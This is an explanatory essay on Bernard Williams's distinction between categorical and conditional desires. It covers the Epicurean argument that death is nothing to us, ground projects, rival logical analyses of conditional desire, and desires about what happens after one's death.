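# Categorical and conditional desires: objections to Bernard Williams's distinction

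## What distinction did Williams draw, and what was it for?

The English moral philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) distinguished categorical from conditional desires to explain why people have reason to avoid death, and why they might still have no reason to want to live for ever. For example, a woman of forty might want a painless old age and also want to finish the book she is writing. If she dies at fifty, it would be odd to say that her wish for a painless old age was disappointed, because she wanted old age to be painless only if she reached it. But if she dies with the manuscript half done, she will not have got something she wanted. And if on a bad day she wonders whether to go on living at all, the book may weigh with her in a way that the hope of a painless old age does not.

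The object of a desire is the state of affairs that the person wants, such as a finished book or an old age without pain. Some desires also have a condition, meaning that the person wants the object on the assumption that some other state of affairs holds. The condition of the wish for a painless old age is that the person lives to be old. Events satisfy a desire when they bring its object about and frustrate it when they rule the object out. A desire with a condition can be satisfied or frustrated only once the condition holds, and if it never does, the desire is cancelled. A desire is conditional on living if its condition is that the person is alive at the relevant time. A categorical desire, in Williams's sense, does not depend on the assumption that the person will be alive, and it can help settle whether they will be.

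### The Epicurean claim and Williams's reply

Williams drew the distinction while answering Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, which survives in Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, Epicurus reasons that all good and evil lie in sensation and that sensation ends with death, so death should not concern anyone. He adds that death has not arrived while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it has, so it affects neither the living nor the dead. He also thinks it foolish to fear death in advance, since something that does no harm when it is present can cause only groundless pain in anticipation.

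The Roman poet Lucretius, in *De Rerum Natura*, argues for the same conclusion from the mortality of the mind. He says that we felt nothing during Rome's wars with Carthage, before we were born, and will feel nothing once body and soul have separated. A few lines later, in the Latin text of the Dickinson College Commentaries, he states his main premise, that a person must exist at the time of any future misery in order to suffer it. Death ends the person's existence, and someone who does not exist cannot be made miserable.

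Williams's reply starts from what a living person wants, so it doesn't depend on anyone suffering after death. In a passage quoted by A. G. Gorman in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited* (2016), he argues that to desire something is, to that extent, to have a reason to resist whatever would prevent one from getting it, and that death prevents one from getting a great many things. The writer, alive at forty, therefore already has a reason to avoid dying before she finishes her book. An Epicurean can still insist that only sensations are good or bad, and so that nothing bad will have happened to her when she is dead. But he then has the difficult task of telling her either that she is wrong to care about the book or that caring about it gives her no reason to protect her chance of finishing it.

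The reply needs the distinction because death does not frustrate every desire. Gorman imagines someone who wants to go on wearing youthful clothes if he lives into his nineties. That desire gives him no reason to live that long. Similarly, wanting to eat whenever he is hungry gives him no reason to stay alive so that he can get hungry. If all desires were like these, death would frustrate none of them, and Lucretius could accept everything Williams says about desire and reasons without giving up anything. So Williams has to hold that at least some desires are different.

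### The two definitions

The first definition appears in "The Makropulos Case: Reflections on the Tedium of Immortality" (1973). Williams pictures a man who considers his future and asks whether he wants to undergo it. If he decides that he does, some desire propels him into the future, and Williams says this desire cannot be conditional on his being alive, because it "itself resolves the question of whether he is going to be alive" (quoted in Scripter 2024, *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*). Such a desire is unconditional or, in Williams's preferred term, categorical. Scripter's examples of conditional desires are small wants, such as to drink a coffee, light a cigarette, or wash the dishes in the sink, which would not be among the man's reasons for carrying on.

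Williams returned to the idea in *Persons, Character and Morality*, the first chapter of *Moral Luck* (1981). He grants that some desires are contingent on the prospect of being alive, but argues that not all can be, since a person who foresees some evil may rationally contemplate suicide and decide against it. The desire that leads such a person to go on living may be general or inchoate. Williams thinks that categorical desires are common and that they don't presuppose the person's existence, because they either prevent the question of that existence from arising or settle it if it does.

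That last clause stops the definition from applying only to people in despair. A happy person does not ask whether to go on, and Williams takes this as a sign that the person has plenty of categorical desires. In the 1973 essay he remarks that the question whether life is desirable "gets by far its best answer in never being asked at all". He uses the man weighing suicide to show desires that, on his view, nearly everyone has nearly all the time.

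Whether a desire is categorical or conditional seems to depend on how the person wants the thing, so two people could want the same dinner in different ways. Subject matter, such as grand ambitions or bodily comforts, doesn't settle it. Coffee is conditional for Scripter, and so is eating when hungry for Gorman, yet lecture notes on Williams from Pomona College give "enjoying a meal" as an example of a categorical desire, alongside seeing the Grand Canyon. Perhaps these examples don't really conflict. A policy of eating when hungry concerns what to do about hunger if it arises, while looking forward to dinner with a friend on Saturday might be a modest reason to still be alive on Saturday. Williams himself allowed that the concerns which propel people may be fairly everyday ones.

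### Ground projects

The 1981 essay also introduces ground projects, which give a person reason to live. Williams describes a ground project as closely bound up with a person's existence and as giving meaning to his life to a significant degree. He thinks a person usually has a "nexus" of such projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if he lost all or most of them. A project can be a ground project even if its failure would not drive the person to suicide, since other things, or the mere hope of them, may keep him going. Gorman accordingly takes a person's reason to go on to consist of many categorical desires in combination.

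The word "project" can mislead. Scripter reports a complaint by the philosopher Susan Wolf that it suggests a finite task to take on and complete, which fits relationships awkwardly because people often just have them and live in them. Scripter answers that Williams meant the word broadly enough to include relationships, and Williams's text supports this reading. Adrian Piper collects the relevant passages in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*. Ground projects need not be selfish or self-centred, they may be altruistic or require self-sacrifice, and they may be more like an involvement with one particular person.

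Piper and Scripter differ slightly over how ground projects relate to categorical desires. Scripter writes as though categorical desires take the form of ground projects. Piper reserves the term "ground project" for a categorical desire that is closely related to the agent's existence, gives his life meaning and a reason, thereby propels him into the future, and may conflict radically with morality. Piper's reading seems preferable because it leaves room for categorical desires too small to be ground projects. Somebody may want to stay alive long enough to see how a serial novel ends, and on a particular evening this desire could decide her in favor of living, even though the novel doesn't give her life meaning.

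### What Williams wanted the distinction to do

Williams first used the distinction to answer Lucretius. In the 1973 essay, he says that categorical desires give a person reason to regard possible death as a misfortune to be avoided, and give others, looking from that person's point of view, reason to regard it the same way. According to the Pomona College notes, someone without categorical desires would be equally well off alive with his conditional desires fulfilled or dead with no desires at all.

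The second use follows from this. If the case against dying rests on categorical desires, it no longer holds once they run out, and Williams thought that in a long enough life they would run out. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Janáček opera, whom an elixir has kept alive for about three hundred years. She has become bored and indifferent, and she refuses to take it again.

Here Williams disagrees with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) outlines their dispute. Nagel holds that death is always an evil, because continued life always makes good things accessible. This is a form of the deprivation account, on which death is bad for a person to the extent that it deprives them of a better continued life. Williams agrees that premature death is a misfortune but thinks it a good thing that we are not immortal. He can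 hold both views because his case against death depends on the person's desires, which they can lose.

Third, Williams used the distinction to argue that an impartial moral theory, such as utilitarianism, asks too much if it requires people to give up the projects that make their lives worth living to them. Scripter points to Williams's example of a man who saves his own partner ahead of others, which Williams justifies by appealing to ground projects. Critics have objected that the same reasoning would protect evil and murderous projects if someone's life was organised around them. That dispute is about the limits of moral demands, and one could side with the critics while accepting Williams's distinction between desires.

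### Three marks of a categorical desire

Williams's definitions give a categorical desire three features: it does not assume that the person will be alive, it helps settle whether the person will be alive, and it gives the person a reason to go on living. Williams moves between these features with a "since" or a "thus", and he never asks whether a desire could have one without another. Later philosophers who object to his distinction question, in one way or another, whether the three features always go together.

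One of the connections looks secure. A desire that rests on the assumption that I will be alive on Saturday cannot help me decide whether to be alive then, just as a preference for an aisle seat cannot help me decide whether to fly. So a desire that does help me decide cannot rest on that assumption. The converse is much less clear. Suppose a man wants it to rain next spring in the village where he was born, whether or not he is there, or even alive. His desire does not rest on the assumption that he will be alive, but it has no bearing on whether to stay alive either, since his living will make no difference to the rain.

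A desire can help settle the question without giving a reason to live, because it may settle it the other way. Williams himself remarks that a ground project may require self-sacrifice. For example, a mother may want her child to survive above everything else. In most circumstances this is an excellent reason for her to stay alive and look after the child, but in a fire it may lead her to go back in and sacrifice her life. Her desire is not conditional on her being alive, but whether it gives her a reason for or against living depends on the circumstances.

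Williams also discusses the bare desire to stay alive. This desire plainly does not assume that one will be alive, and it keeps people going. He says humanity would wither if the drive to keep alive were not stronger than any reasons people perceive for doing so. Yet he doubts that it could serve as the minimum categorical desire, because when someone seriously asks whether to go on living, the bare desire is not enough to work out an answer. It has to be supplemented by a desire for something else, even if only the desire that future desires should arise and be satisfied. A desire can therefore "settle" whether one will live in two senses, by keeping a person alive or by giving an answer to someone who asks why he should stay alive. The drive to survive does the first much better than the second.

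Because there are several marks to choose from, readers have defined "categorical desire" in different ways. Gorman counts whatever can fill the blank in "I want to stay alive so that I can …", which defines these desires by the reason they give for living. The Pomona College notes similarly describe them as things one wants to be alive for, and explain that being alive is the only way to satisfy them. *Williams on immortality*, an earlier set of notes for the same Pomona course, asks whether getting rid of the desire would satisfy it as well as achieving its aim would. That test concerns what counts as satisfaction and doesn't mention being alive. Gorman, who needs only an intuitive distinction for an argument about immortality, notes that there are reasons to think one desire might belong to both of Williams's classes, but sets the worry aside.

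## What makes a desire conditional?

If an early death cancels the wish for a painless old age without satisfying or frustrating it, then what Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, calls the standard view of desire is mistaken. On this view, a desire relates a person to a proposition, and the desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false. Most philosophers assume that every proposition is either true or false, so the standard view implies that every desire is either satisfied or frustrated.

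In the usual example against the standard view, Tom wants to eat later but then loses the desire. In one version, he eats anyway to avoid offending his host. Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (*Desires*, 2008) think it "just wrong" to say that this satisfies his earlier desire. In the other version, he goes to bed without eating, and they think it equally wrong to say that this frustrates it. The standard view implies both of the claims they reject.

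The philosopher Derek Parfit described desires like Tom's as "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". A persistence-conditional desire is a desire for something only if one still wants it when the time comes. One of Parfit's examples is wanting to go swimming when the moon rises. The wish for a painless old age seems to have a different condition, being alive. The two conditions are easy to confuse because a dead person no longer wants anything. For both kinds of desire, one can ask what the "if" adds.

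### Wanting a conditional to be true

One answer keeps the standard view but changes the proposition. According to Shaw, Stephen Schiffer and Ingmar Persson are among those who think that the content of a desire like Tom's is a conditional proposition, so that he wants, roughly, to eat if he still feels like eating. The simplest reading of this "if" is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. When Tom goes to bed no longer wanting to eat, the first part is false, so the conditional is true and he has got what he wanted.

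Suppose a man wants to be free of pain on Saturday if he is alive then, but he dies on Friday. Let *A* be the proposition that he is alive on Saturday and *F* the proposition that he is free of pain then. On this analysis he wants *A* → *F*, which is equivalent to "not *A*, or *F*". His death makes *A* false and so satisfies his desire. If a desire gives a person some reason to do whatever would satisfy it, this man's desire gives him as good a reason to die before Saturday as to take painkillers.

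According to *A Puzzle About Desire*, it is plausible that an ideally rational agent who desires a conditional and knows that its first part is true also desires its second part. The analysis seems to need something like this principle to explain how the man's conditional wish becomes an ordinary wish to be free of pain on Saturday once he knows he will be alive then. But *A* → *F* is logically equivalent to "not *F* → not *A*". So if he learns that he will be in pain on Saturday, the same principle implies that he wants not to be alive on Saturday. Some people in severe pain do want this, but it shouldn't follow logically from wanting to be comfortable for as long as one lives.

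A different kind of conditional may not help. The linguist Kai von Fintel, in *Conditional desires*, gives the example of a football fan who wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League but, if they don't, wants Barcelona to win. Dortmund win in all the outcomes the fan likes best. The material conditional "if Dortmund don't win, Barcelona do" is true in all of those outcomes, but so is "if Dortmund don't win, Real Madrid do", and the fan may hate Real Madrid. Philosophers often prefer a conditional whose truth depends on the most similar possible situations in which its first part is true. But if Dortmund don't win, which club wins in the most similar situations might depend on the strength of the teams, not on the fan's loyalties.

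Von Fintel does allow that people sometimes want a conditional to be true. In one of his examples, people want a light to go on if someone opens the door, which means they want the light and the door to be connected in the right way. He distinguishes this from a restricted desire, in which someone considers only the possibilities where the condition holds and prefers those where the desired outcome also occurs. The fan's wish about Barcelona is restricted in this way, and the man's wish about Saturday seems to be too.

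### Wanting both things together

Another way to keep the standard view is to say that the man wants the conjunction *A* and *F*, that is, to be alive on Saturday and free of pain. If he dies on Friday, the conjunction is false, so his death frustrates the desire.

Some wishes that people express with "if" are really unconditional desires for two things together. In *Desires with Presuppositions*, a discussion of McDaniel and Bradley's paper, Richard Chappell (2008) considers someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar. He thinks it more plausible that she simply wants tea and sugar. If there is no sugar, she doesn't get what she wanted, and she may well be annoyed.

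But the conjunctive analysis is wrong about the desires that Williams called conditional. Someone who wants two things together has a reason to bring about both, so the man would have a reason to stay alive until Saturday in order to be free of pain then. Tom would have a reason to keep up his appetite, perhaps by skipping his afternoon snack. And Gorman's man who would like to wear youthful clothes in his nineties would have a reason to live that long, which Gorman denied. If all conditional desires were desires for conjunctions, every desire that Williams thought conditional on living would count in favor of living, and there would be nothing special about categorical desires.

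### Being disposed to want something later

A third possibility is that a person with a conditional desire doesn't yet have a desire. The man is merely disposed to want freedom from pain on Saturday if he is alive then. Since he dies on Friday, he never acquires the desire, so there is nothing for his death to satisfy or frustrate. On this analysis, he has no reason to live and no reason to die, which is the result Williams needs.

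However, it doesn't fit the way people act on such wishes in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the action-based theory as the most widely held theory of desire. In its more sophisticated form, the theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. One can have this disposition without acting on it, as when a woman craves a mango but is unwilling to go to the shop for one. So if a woman of forty does back exercises so that she will be free of pain at eighty, the theory implies that she already has the desire to be free of pain then. A desire she will only start to have at eighty does not, by itself, explain why she exercises at forty.

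A defender of the dispositional analysis might answer that she foresees what she will want at eighty and now wants to satisfy her future desires. But presumably she wants this only if she lives to have those desires. Her present desire is then conditional too, and the defender still has to explain what makes it conditional.

Some people also have the conditional desire without the disposition. Von Fintel takes an example from the linguist Robert Pasternak: "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me." The speaker is expressing a wish he has now, and as a zombie he may well prefer not to be shot. More realistically, a woman might state in writing that she wants the hospital to turn off her ventilator if she is ever permanently unconscious. She has this wish now, but she won't want anything if that happens. Someone can also have the disposition without the conditional desire. "If I have three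 cups of coffee, I will want to work all night" is a prediction about a later desire, and the speaker may now dread the prospect.

### Two propositions and a bet

McDaniel and Bradley change the desire relation itself. As Chappell explains their view, a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and its condition. If the condition fails, the desire is cancelled. Unconditional desires have the same structure, but their condition is trivial and holds whatever happens. On this account, the writer's desire to finish her book has a trivial condition, while her desire for a painless old age has the condition that she reaches old age.

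McDaniel and Bradley compare a conditional desire to a conditional bet. Suppose two friends bet on a race on the condition that the track is dry. If it rains, the bet is off and neither wins or loses. They also draw on P. F. Strawson's view of the sentence "the king of France is wise". France has no king, so Strawson thought the question of whether the statement was true or false did not arise. Similarly, a child may want Santa Claus to have a nice Christmas. Santa does not exist, but it would be strange to conclude that this thwarts the child's wish.

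The account becomes complicated in Tom's case because his desire to eat is conditional on his still having it. That desire is itself conditional, so a full statement of the condition has to mention the condition again. Shaw notes that McDaniel and Bradley recognise this and offer a more complex analysis to deal with it. The desires that interested Williams, which are conditional on living, don't raise this difficulty, because "he is alive on Saturday" doesn't mention any desire.

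A single proposition can also allow a third outcome. Von Fintel discusses a conditional, based on work by the logician Nuel Belnap, that is true if the condition and the object both hold, false if the condition holds and the object doesn't, and neither true nor false if the condition fails. If this is the kind of proposition the man wants to be true, his death leaves it without a truth value, and his desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. Williams's distinction therefore doesn't depend on whether desire is a relation to two propositions, as long as there is a third outcome.

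The exact condition matters. Lennertz (2021), in *Probabilistic Antecedents and Conditional Attitudes*, asks what it is to intend to go to a baseball game if it is likely that a particular pitcher will play, and suggests that such attitudes look different from ordinary conditional ones. Suppose a woman wants to have savings if she is likely to live to old age, and she dies in an accident at fifty without any. She was likely to live to old age, so the condition seems to have held, and her desire seems to have gone unsatisfied. If her desire had been conditional on actually reaching old age, the accident would have cancelled it.

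### The four analyses compared

The table applies each analysis to the man who wants to be free of pain on Saturday if he is alive then, but dies on Friday.

| Analysis | What he wants before he dies | Status of the desire after his death | Reason to live or die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | That he is either free of pain on Saturday or not alive then | Satisfied | A reason to die, since dying is one way to get what he wants |
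| Conjunction | That he is alive on Saturday and free of pain | Frustrated | A reason to live, since living is part of what he wants |
| Disposition to desire | Nothing yet, though he would want to be free of pain if he lived | Never yet held | None at present |
| Relation to two propositions | That he is free of pain (object), if he is alive (condition) | Cancelled | None, unless cancellation counts as better or worse than the other two outcomes |

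The last row includes "unless" because a cancelled desire might still bear on whether to live. Chappell suggests that the obvious way for a utilitarian to count desires is to give satisfied desires positive value, frustrated desires negative value, and cancelled desires no significance. For illustration, let these values be +1, −1 and 0, and let *p* be the probability that the man will be free of pain if he lives. If we count only this desire, the expected value of living is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and the value of dying is 0. If *p* is 0.9, the expected value of living is 0.8, so the desire counts in favor of staying alive. If *p* is 0.2, the expected value is −0.6, so the desire counts in favor of dying.

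On this way of counting, a desire conditional on living would help settle whether to live, which Williams thought only categorical desires could do. The comparison with betting doesn't rule this out. Someone who has bet on a strong favorite may be disappointed when the bet is cancelled, even though she has lost nothing, because she expected to win. In the comments below his post, Chappell suggests that having a conditional desire may involve preferring that it be satisfied rather than cancelled.

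To avoid this result, Williams would have to deny that a cancelled desire scores zero on the same scale. The man would then rank a painless Saturday above a painful one, but his desire would not rank either against being dead. In decision theory this is a conditional preference, a ranking of outcomes that all share some assumption. This seems the more natural way to understand Gorman's example, because it is hard to believe that a man with no wish to reach his nineties gains something by getting there and putting on youthful clothes.

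Pain is a harder case, because many people think the prospect of agony does give a person a reason to die. But perhaps that reason comes from another desire. A patient may want to be comfortable if he is alive, and also want, unconditionally, not to be in agony. His death would cancel the first desire but satisfy the second.

A conditional desire may also involve more than a conditional preference. Chappell imagines someone who will crave chocolate whatever happens. It would be better for her to have some than to crave it and go without, but it doesn't follow that she now has any desire for chocolate, even a conditional one. Bradley replied that a desire is "warmer" than a preference and has a pull, like an urge. If he is right, some supposed desires conditional on living may not be desires at all. For example, most people would prefer a comfortable hospital bed to a hard one if they ever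 needed one, but few feel any pull towards hospital beds.

### Does "satisfied" have several meanings?

Shaw thinks McDaniel and Bradley's examples don't show that desires need a third status, because the puzzle about Tom arises from using "satisfied" in different senses. "Tom's desire" may refer to what he wants or to his state of wanting it. What he wants can be "satisfied" only in the sense of being true. His state of wanting it can be satisfied either by having a true content, as a true belief does, or by coming to an end in the normal way.

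Hunger normally ends when a person has eaten enough. A pill that removed the desire to eat would end it without satisfying it in this sense. Shaw quotes Wittgenstein's joke against Bertrand Russell that if someone punched me in the stomach and took away my appetite, Russell's theory would imply that I had wanted the punch all along. Conversely, a person with an insatiable desire to eat may be eating, so the content of the desire is true, but the desire remains as strong as before.

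Shaw uses these senses to remove the contradiction. When Tom eats out of politeness, what he earlier wanted comes true, and in that sense it isn't wrong to call his desire satisfied. But the desire did not end in the normal way, because it ended before he ate. When he goes to bed instead, what he wanted does not come true and the desire has ended abnormally, so it is correct to call it not satisfied. Someone who still objects to the word "frustrated" may be thinking of a feeling of frustration, in which case defenders of the standard view can write "not satisfied" instead. Shaw leaves open whether any desire could require McDaniel and Bradley's account, and allows that the account may be worth accepting because it solves other puzzles.

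This reply works better for Tom's hunger than for the two desires of the writer who dies at fifty. She doesn't get the painless old age she wanted, and her desire for it ended with her death, which is not the normal way for it to end. The same is true of her desire to finish the book. In each of Shaw's three senses of "satisfied", the two desires are either both satisfied or both unsatisfied, so these senses cannot explain why her death seems to deprive her of something she wanted in the case of the book but not in the case of the painless old age.

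Shaw suggests another way to draw a contrast, based on reasons. If someone wanted a moonlight swim and no longer does, the old wish gives nobody a reason to make sure that she swims. But if Alice wanted her friends to play David Bowie's "Heroes" at her funeral, her executor has some reason to arrange it, even though Alice no longer has any mental states. Similarly, the writer's editor may have a reason to get the book finished, while nobody has a reason to do anything about her painless old age. However, this may just be because nobody can give a dead woman an old age. If she had longed to see Rome, and had stayed alive through a bad illness in order to see it, that wish would have helped settle whether she lived, but her executor could do nothing about it either.

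### Unstated limits on what one wants

Another reply is that people rarely state everything they want. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie. She says she wants to drink some milk but the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she doesn't drink it. They argue that Millie does want to drink milk, since she wouldn't have to take this back if someone pointed out that she wants fresh milk. But people are disposed to do what they believe would satisfy their desires, and she isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk. So only certain ways of drinking milk would satisfy her desire.

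One might object that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk but has stronger desires against it, such as the desire not to be sick. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche but doesn't because it would ruin her. Unlike Portia, who sees something attractive in buying the car, Millie sees nothing attractive in drinking the spoiled milk. They also describe Trina, who wants a tree in her yard to hide her neighbor's plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees available are bonsais. Trina has no desire against having one planted, but she makes no effort to do so because it would be no use to her.

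Perhaps the man who wants to be free of pain has left unstated that he doesn't want to achieve this by dying. That would explain, without a condition, why his death doesn't satisfy his desire. But it would not explain why his death doesn't frustrate it. If Millie drinks the spoiled milk, she still hasn't got what she wanted, just as she hasn't if she drinks nothing. If the man's desire were like Millie's, his death would frustrate it, and he would have a reason to avoid dying.

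Grant and Phillips-Brown's method seems more useful here than their conclusion. We can ask what the man would be disposed to do if he had no other desires that bore on whether to live. If he wanted the material conditional to be true, he would be somewhat inclined to die to make it true. If he wanted the conjunction to be true, he would be somewhat inclined to stay alive for the sake of a painless Saturday. Suppose he has neither inclination, but takes his painkillers whenever he expects to be alive the next day. Then he is like Trina, indifferent rather than torn, and neither analysis fits him. McDaniel and Bradley's account describes such a person well, though whether anyone's wish to be free of pain is really like this is a further question.

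Grant and Phillips-Brown also show why we shouldn't explain cancellation by saying that the dead feel no disappointment. They imagine someone who wants his name to live on after his death. He knows he won't be around to feel satisfied if it does, and he takes no pleasure in merely trying, yet he still works towards it. He is trying to satisfy his desire, not to produce a feeling of satisfaction. If the absence of feeling were enough to cancel a desire, his death would cancel this one too.

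### Telling a cancelled desire from an outweighed one

When a person gives up something he wants because he wants something else more, it can look as if the condition of his desire has failed. Chappell criticises McDaniel and Bradley for confusing the two. They had suggested that an ordinary desire, such as wanting Bob to be happy, is conditional on its fulfilment not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Chappell says he would still want Bob to be happy in that case, but would want even more to avoid the deaths. Bradley agreed in the comments that this seems a better description of the example.

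Chappell's test is to ask whether going without the object is in some way bad from the point of view of the person who desires it. He would still be sorry that Bob was unhappy, so the billion deaths outweigh his desire for Bob's happiness without cancelling it. But suppose he wants an ice cream later if he still feels like one, and when the time comes he doesn't feel like one. Going without is then not bad for him in any way. If someone had asked him beforehand whether he wanted the ice cream even if he no longer felt like it, he would have answered, "of course not!"

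The test helps when someone decides to die. Imagine a patient in severe pain who wants to see his daughter's wedding in June and also wants the hospital to serve his dinners hot. In April he decides to refuse further treatment, knowing that he will die within a week. He is very sorry to miss the wedding, but it would be absurd for him to be sorry about missing hot dinners in May. His decision outweighs the desire to see the wedding and cancels the desire for hot dinners. So someone who chooses to die may still have had strong categorical desires that were outweighed by something stronger.

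The test is harder to apply to the wish for a painless old age. The writer has no point of view after her death, so she has to consider the matter while she is alive. Suppose she compares two possible lives in which she dies at fifty. In one, she would otherwise have had thirty comfortable years, and in the other, thirty years of pain. She will probably think it worse to miss the comfortable years, which suggests that her death does more than cancel her wish for comfort. A defender of Williams could reply that she regrets losing thirty good years, and that she would have lost just as much if she had never thought about her old age.

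## Could every desire be conditional on being alive?

Williams himself raises the most sweeping objection to his distinction. In the 1973 essay he considers the suggestion that every desire is conditional on being alive, so that if a person dies "all bets are off". On this view, the writer wants to finish her book if she lives, just as she wants to be free of pain if she lives to be old. If she dies at fifty, her death cancels both desires rather than frustrating them.

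The suggestion is somewhat plausible, because people leave out conditions when they say what they want. Someone who says he wants to go to Lisbon in June probably doesn't want to go if there is a war there. Perhaps "if I am alive" is also a condition, too obvious to state.

An Epicurean would welcome the claim that every desire is conditional on being alive. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), discussing Steven Luper's book *The Philosophy of Death*, sets out an argument that death is bad for us because it thwarts our desires, and whatever thwarts our desires is bad for us. The blog points out that the best-known Epicurean arguments are mainly directed at the deprivation account, so an Epicurean needs a different reply here. If the claim is true, the Epicurean can reply that death doesn't thwart any desires.

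### The person who decides to go on

Williams tests the universal claim against someone who is weighing whether to live. His argument has five steps:

1. A person who foresees some evil can rationally ask whether to go on living.
2. He decides to go on, and some desire moves him to do so.
3. While he is deciding, he cannot assume that he will be alive, because that is the question he is trying to answer.
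4. A desire conditional on being alive bears only on what happens if he is alive, so it cannot help him answer the question.
5. The desire that moved him was therefore not conditional on being alive, and the universal claim is false.

In the version that Gorman quotes, Williams needs only that we can "imagine a person rationally contemplating suicide", however rarely this happens. If the universal claim is supposed to follow from what desire is, one imaginable case refutes it. The person's decision doesn't affect this. If he had chosen to die to escape pain, that desire would not have depended on the assumption that he would be alive either.

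Someone might challenge step 4 by assigning a cancelled desire a value of zero. A man with only conditional desires could then decide to live because he expects to satisfy most of them. But this doesn't help the Epicurean, because the man would then have a reason to avoid death even though his death would frustrate none of his desires. He can be indifferent to death only if he doesn't rank cancellation against satisfaction and frustration at all, and in that case his conditional desires can't help him decide whether to live.

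### One desire or many?

The argument shows at most that one person has one desire that is not conditional on being alive. Williams needs more to answer Lucretius, because he thinks death is usually a misfortune, and most people have never seriously asked whether to go on living. He takes this as a sign that they have plenty of categorical desires, but it seems weak evidence. A dog never asks either, and a person may not ask because he is busy or the thought frightens him.

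Asking whether to go on living may also change what a person wants. Suppose a man's sister is getting married in May. In January he looks forward to the wedding on the assumption that he will be alive. In February, during a bad period, he asks himself whether to go on living, thinks of the wedding, and decides that he wants to be there. His desire now helps settle the question, as a categorical desire does, but it may have been only conditional in January.

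What people do to stay alive for the sake of something else is better evidence. A woman with a heart condition may take up swimming, which she hates, because she wants to see her grandchildren grow up. If she would quit were it not for them, her desire seems to give her a reason to live, even if she has never thought of ending her life. Many people do things like this, but we learn that by observing them. The argument about the man who decides to go on doesn't establish it.

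### Could something other than a desire move him?

According to step 2, a desire moves the man to go on living, but he might instead go on from habit. He might ask the question on Sunday night, reach no answer, and get up for work on Monday. Or he might go on because of a drive to stay alive. Both surely happen, but in neither case has he decided to go on for a reason, as he has in the case Williams describes. Anyone who defends the universal claim this way must hold that nobody ever decides to live for a reason, and that people who say they went on for their children are always mistaken about what moved them.

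A judgment of value is a more serious alternative. The man may judge that he owes it to his daughter to stay alive, and act on this judgment without feeling any wish to live. On the action-based theory of desire, he desires to stay alive because he is disposed to do what he believes will keep him alive. But this saves step 2 only by counting as a desire almost anything that moves a person to act. If desires have to be "warm", as Bradley thinks, the man may have no desire that settles the question.

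All his desires could then be conditional on being alive, but this would be of little help to an Epicurean. The man's judgment cannot rest on the assumption that he will be alive, for the same reason that a desire could not, and he takes the judgment to give him a reason to avoid death. The Epicurean would have to claim that all judgments of value are conditional on being alive too. This is implausible, since people often judge that it matters whether a forest is still standing in three hundred years.

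### Conditional on something else

Williams calls the desire that settles whether to go on living "unconditional", but his argument shows only that it is not conditional on the person's being alive. Suppose a woman decides to go on living because she wants to nurse her sick husband at home if the hospital discharges him. Her desire lapses if the hospital keeps him, but as long as he may come home, it can give her a reason to live. A categorical desire can therefore have a condition, as long as that condition doesn't include the person's being alive.

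Some conditions implicitly require being alive. A persistence-conditional desire is conditional on the person still having it when the time comes, and the dead have no desires. So if all desires were persistence-conditional, every desire would be conditional on being alive.

### What people want to happen after their deaths

People also have desires about what happens after they die. These count against the claim that every desire is conditional on being alive, even if we set aside the case of someone considering suicide. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, takes an example from the philosopher David Boonin. Alice wants her husband Ted to scatter her ashes at the top of her favorite mountain, but after her death he flushes them down the toilet. Boonin argues that Ted harms her, on the principle that an event harms a person if the person wants something to be true and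 the event makes it false.

If Alice wanted her ashes scattered on the mountain only on condition that she was alive at the time, the condition could never hold, because she would have no ashes until she was dead. Nothing Ted did could then satisfy or frustrate her desire. It is hard to believe that her desire was conditional in this way, given that she chose the mountain and told her husband about it. An Epicurean can say that she felt nothing and so Ted did not harm her, but still has to admit that he frustrated her desire.

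A defender of the universal claim might say that Alice's desire to have her ashes scattered is conditional on her being alive when she has the desire, not when Ted has the ashes. Every desire is conditional on being alive in this sense, if only because the dead have no desires. But the condition is met when she forms the desire, and her later death doesn't change that. On this reading the universal claim is true, but it no longer implies that death cancels any desire.

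Boonin does think many desires about the future are persistence-conditional. In another of Asker's examples, Chris wants to listen to rock music on his fiftieth birthday, but perhaps only if he still wants to then.

Asker contrasts this with wanting to remain a Buddhist in old age whether or not one still wants to be a Buddhist by then. She calls such a desire unconditional, meaning that it doesn't depend on one's continuing to have it. But a person might have this desire only on the assumption that she reaches old age, in which case an early death would cancel it. So desires like this one, unlike Alice's, don't refute the universal claim.

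Alice might well say that she would not want the mountain if she changed her mind, but that doesn't make her desire persistence-conditional, because dying is not changing one's mind. Luper's entry on death in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we hold most of our aims tentatively, because we expect to revise them, and that failing to get something no longer harms us if we have voluntarily stopped wanting it. On this account, Alice could have released Ted from her request by changing her mind, but her death doesn't release him. Her desire has the condition "unless I give it up", which is easy to mistake for "only if I still want it then".

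Such desires need not be noble or even kind. In *Epicurus' Dying Wishes*, Warren mentions Williams's example of a madman who wants someone to hold a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral because it would be such a striking event. Williams stipulates that the madman doesn't believe in life after death, so he isn't hoping to watch it after he dies.

### Epicurus's will

Epicurus left a will, and Cicero used it against him. According to Warren, Epicurus left his property to two Athenian citizens, Amynomachus and Timocrates, on condition that they let his successor Hermarchus and the other Epicureans use the Garden, his school. Hermarchus and some of the others were not Athenians, so they could not legally inherit it. Epicurus also, unusually, lodged a document of bequest in the Athenian state archive. Cicero asks why someone who thinks nothing after death concerns us would take such trouble.

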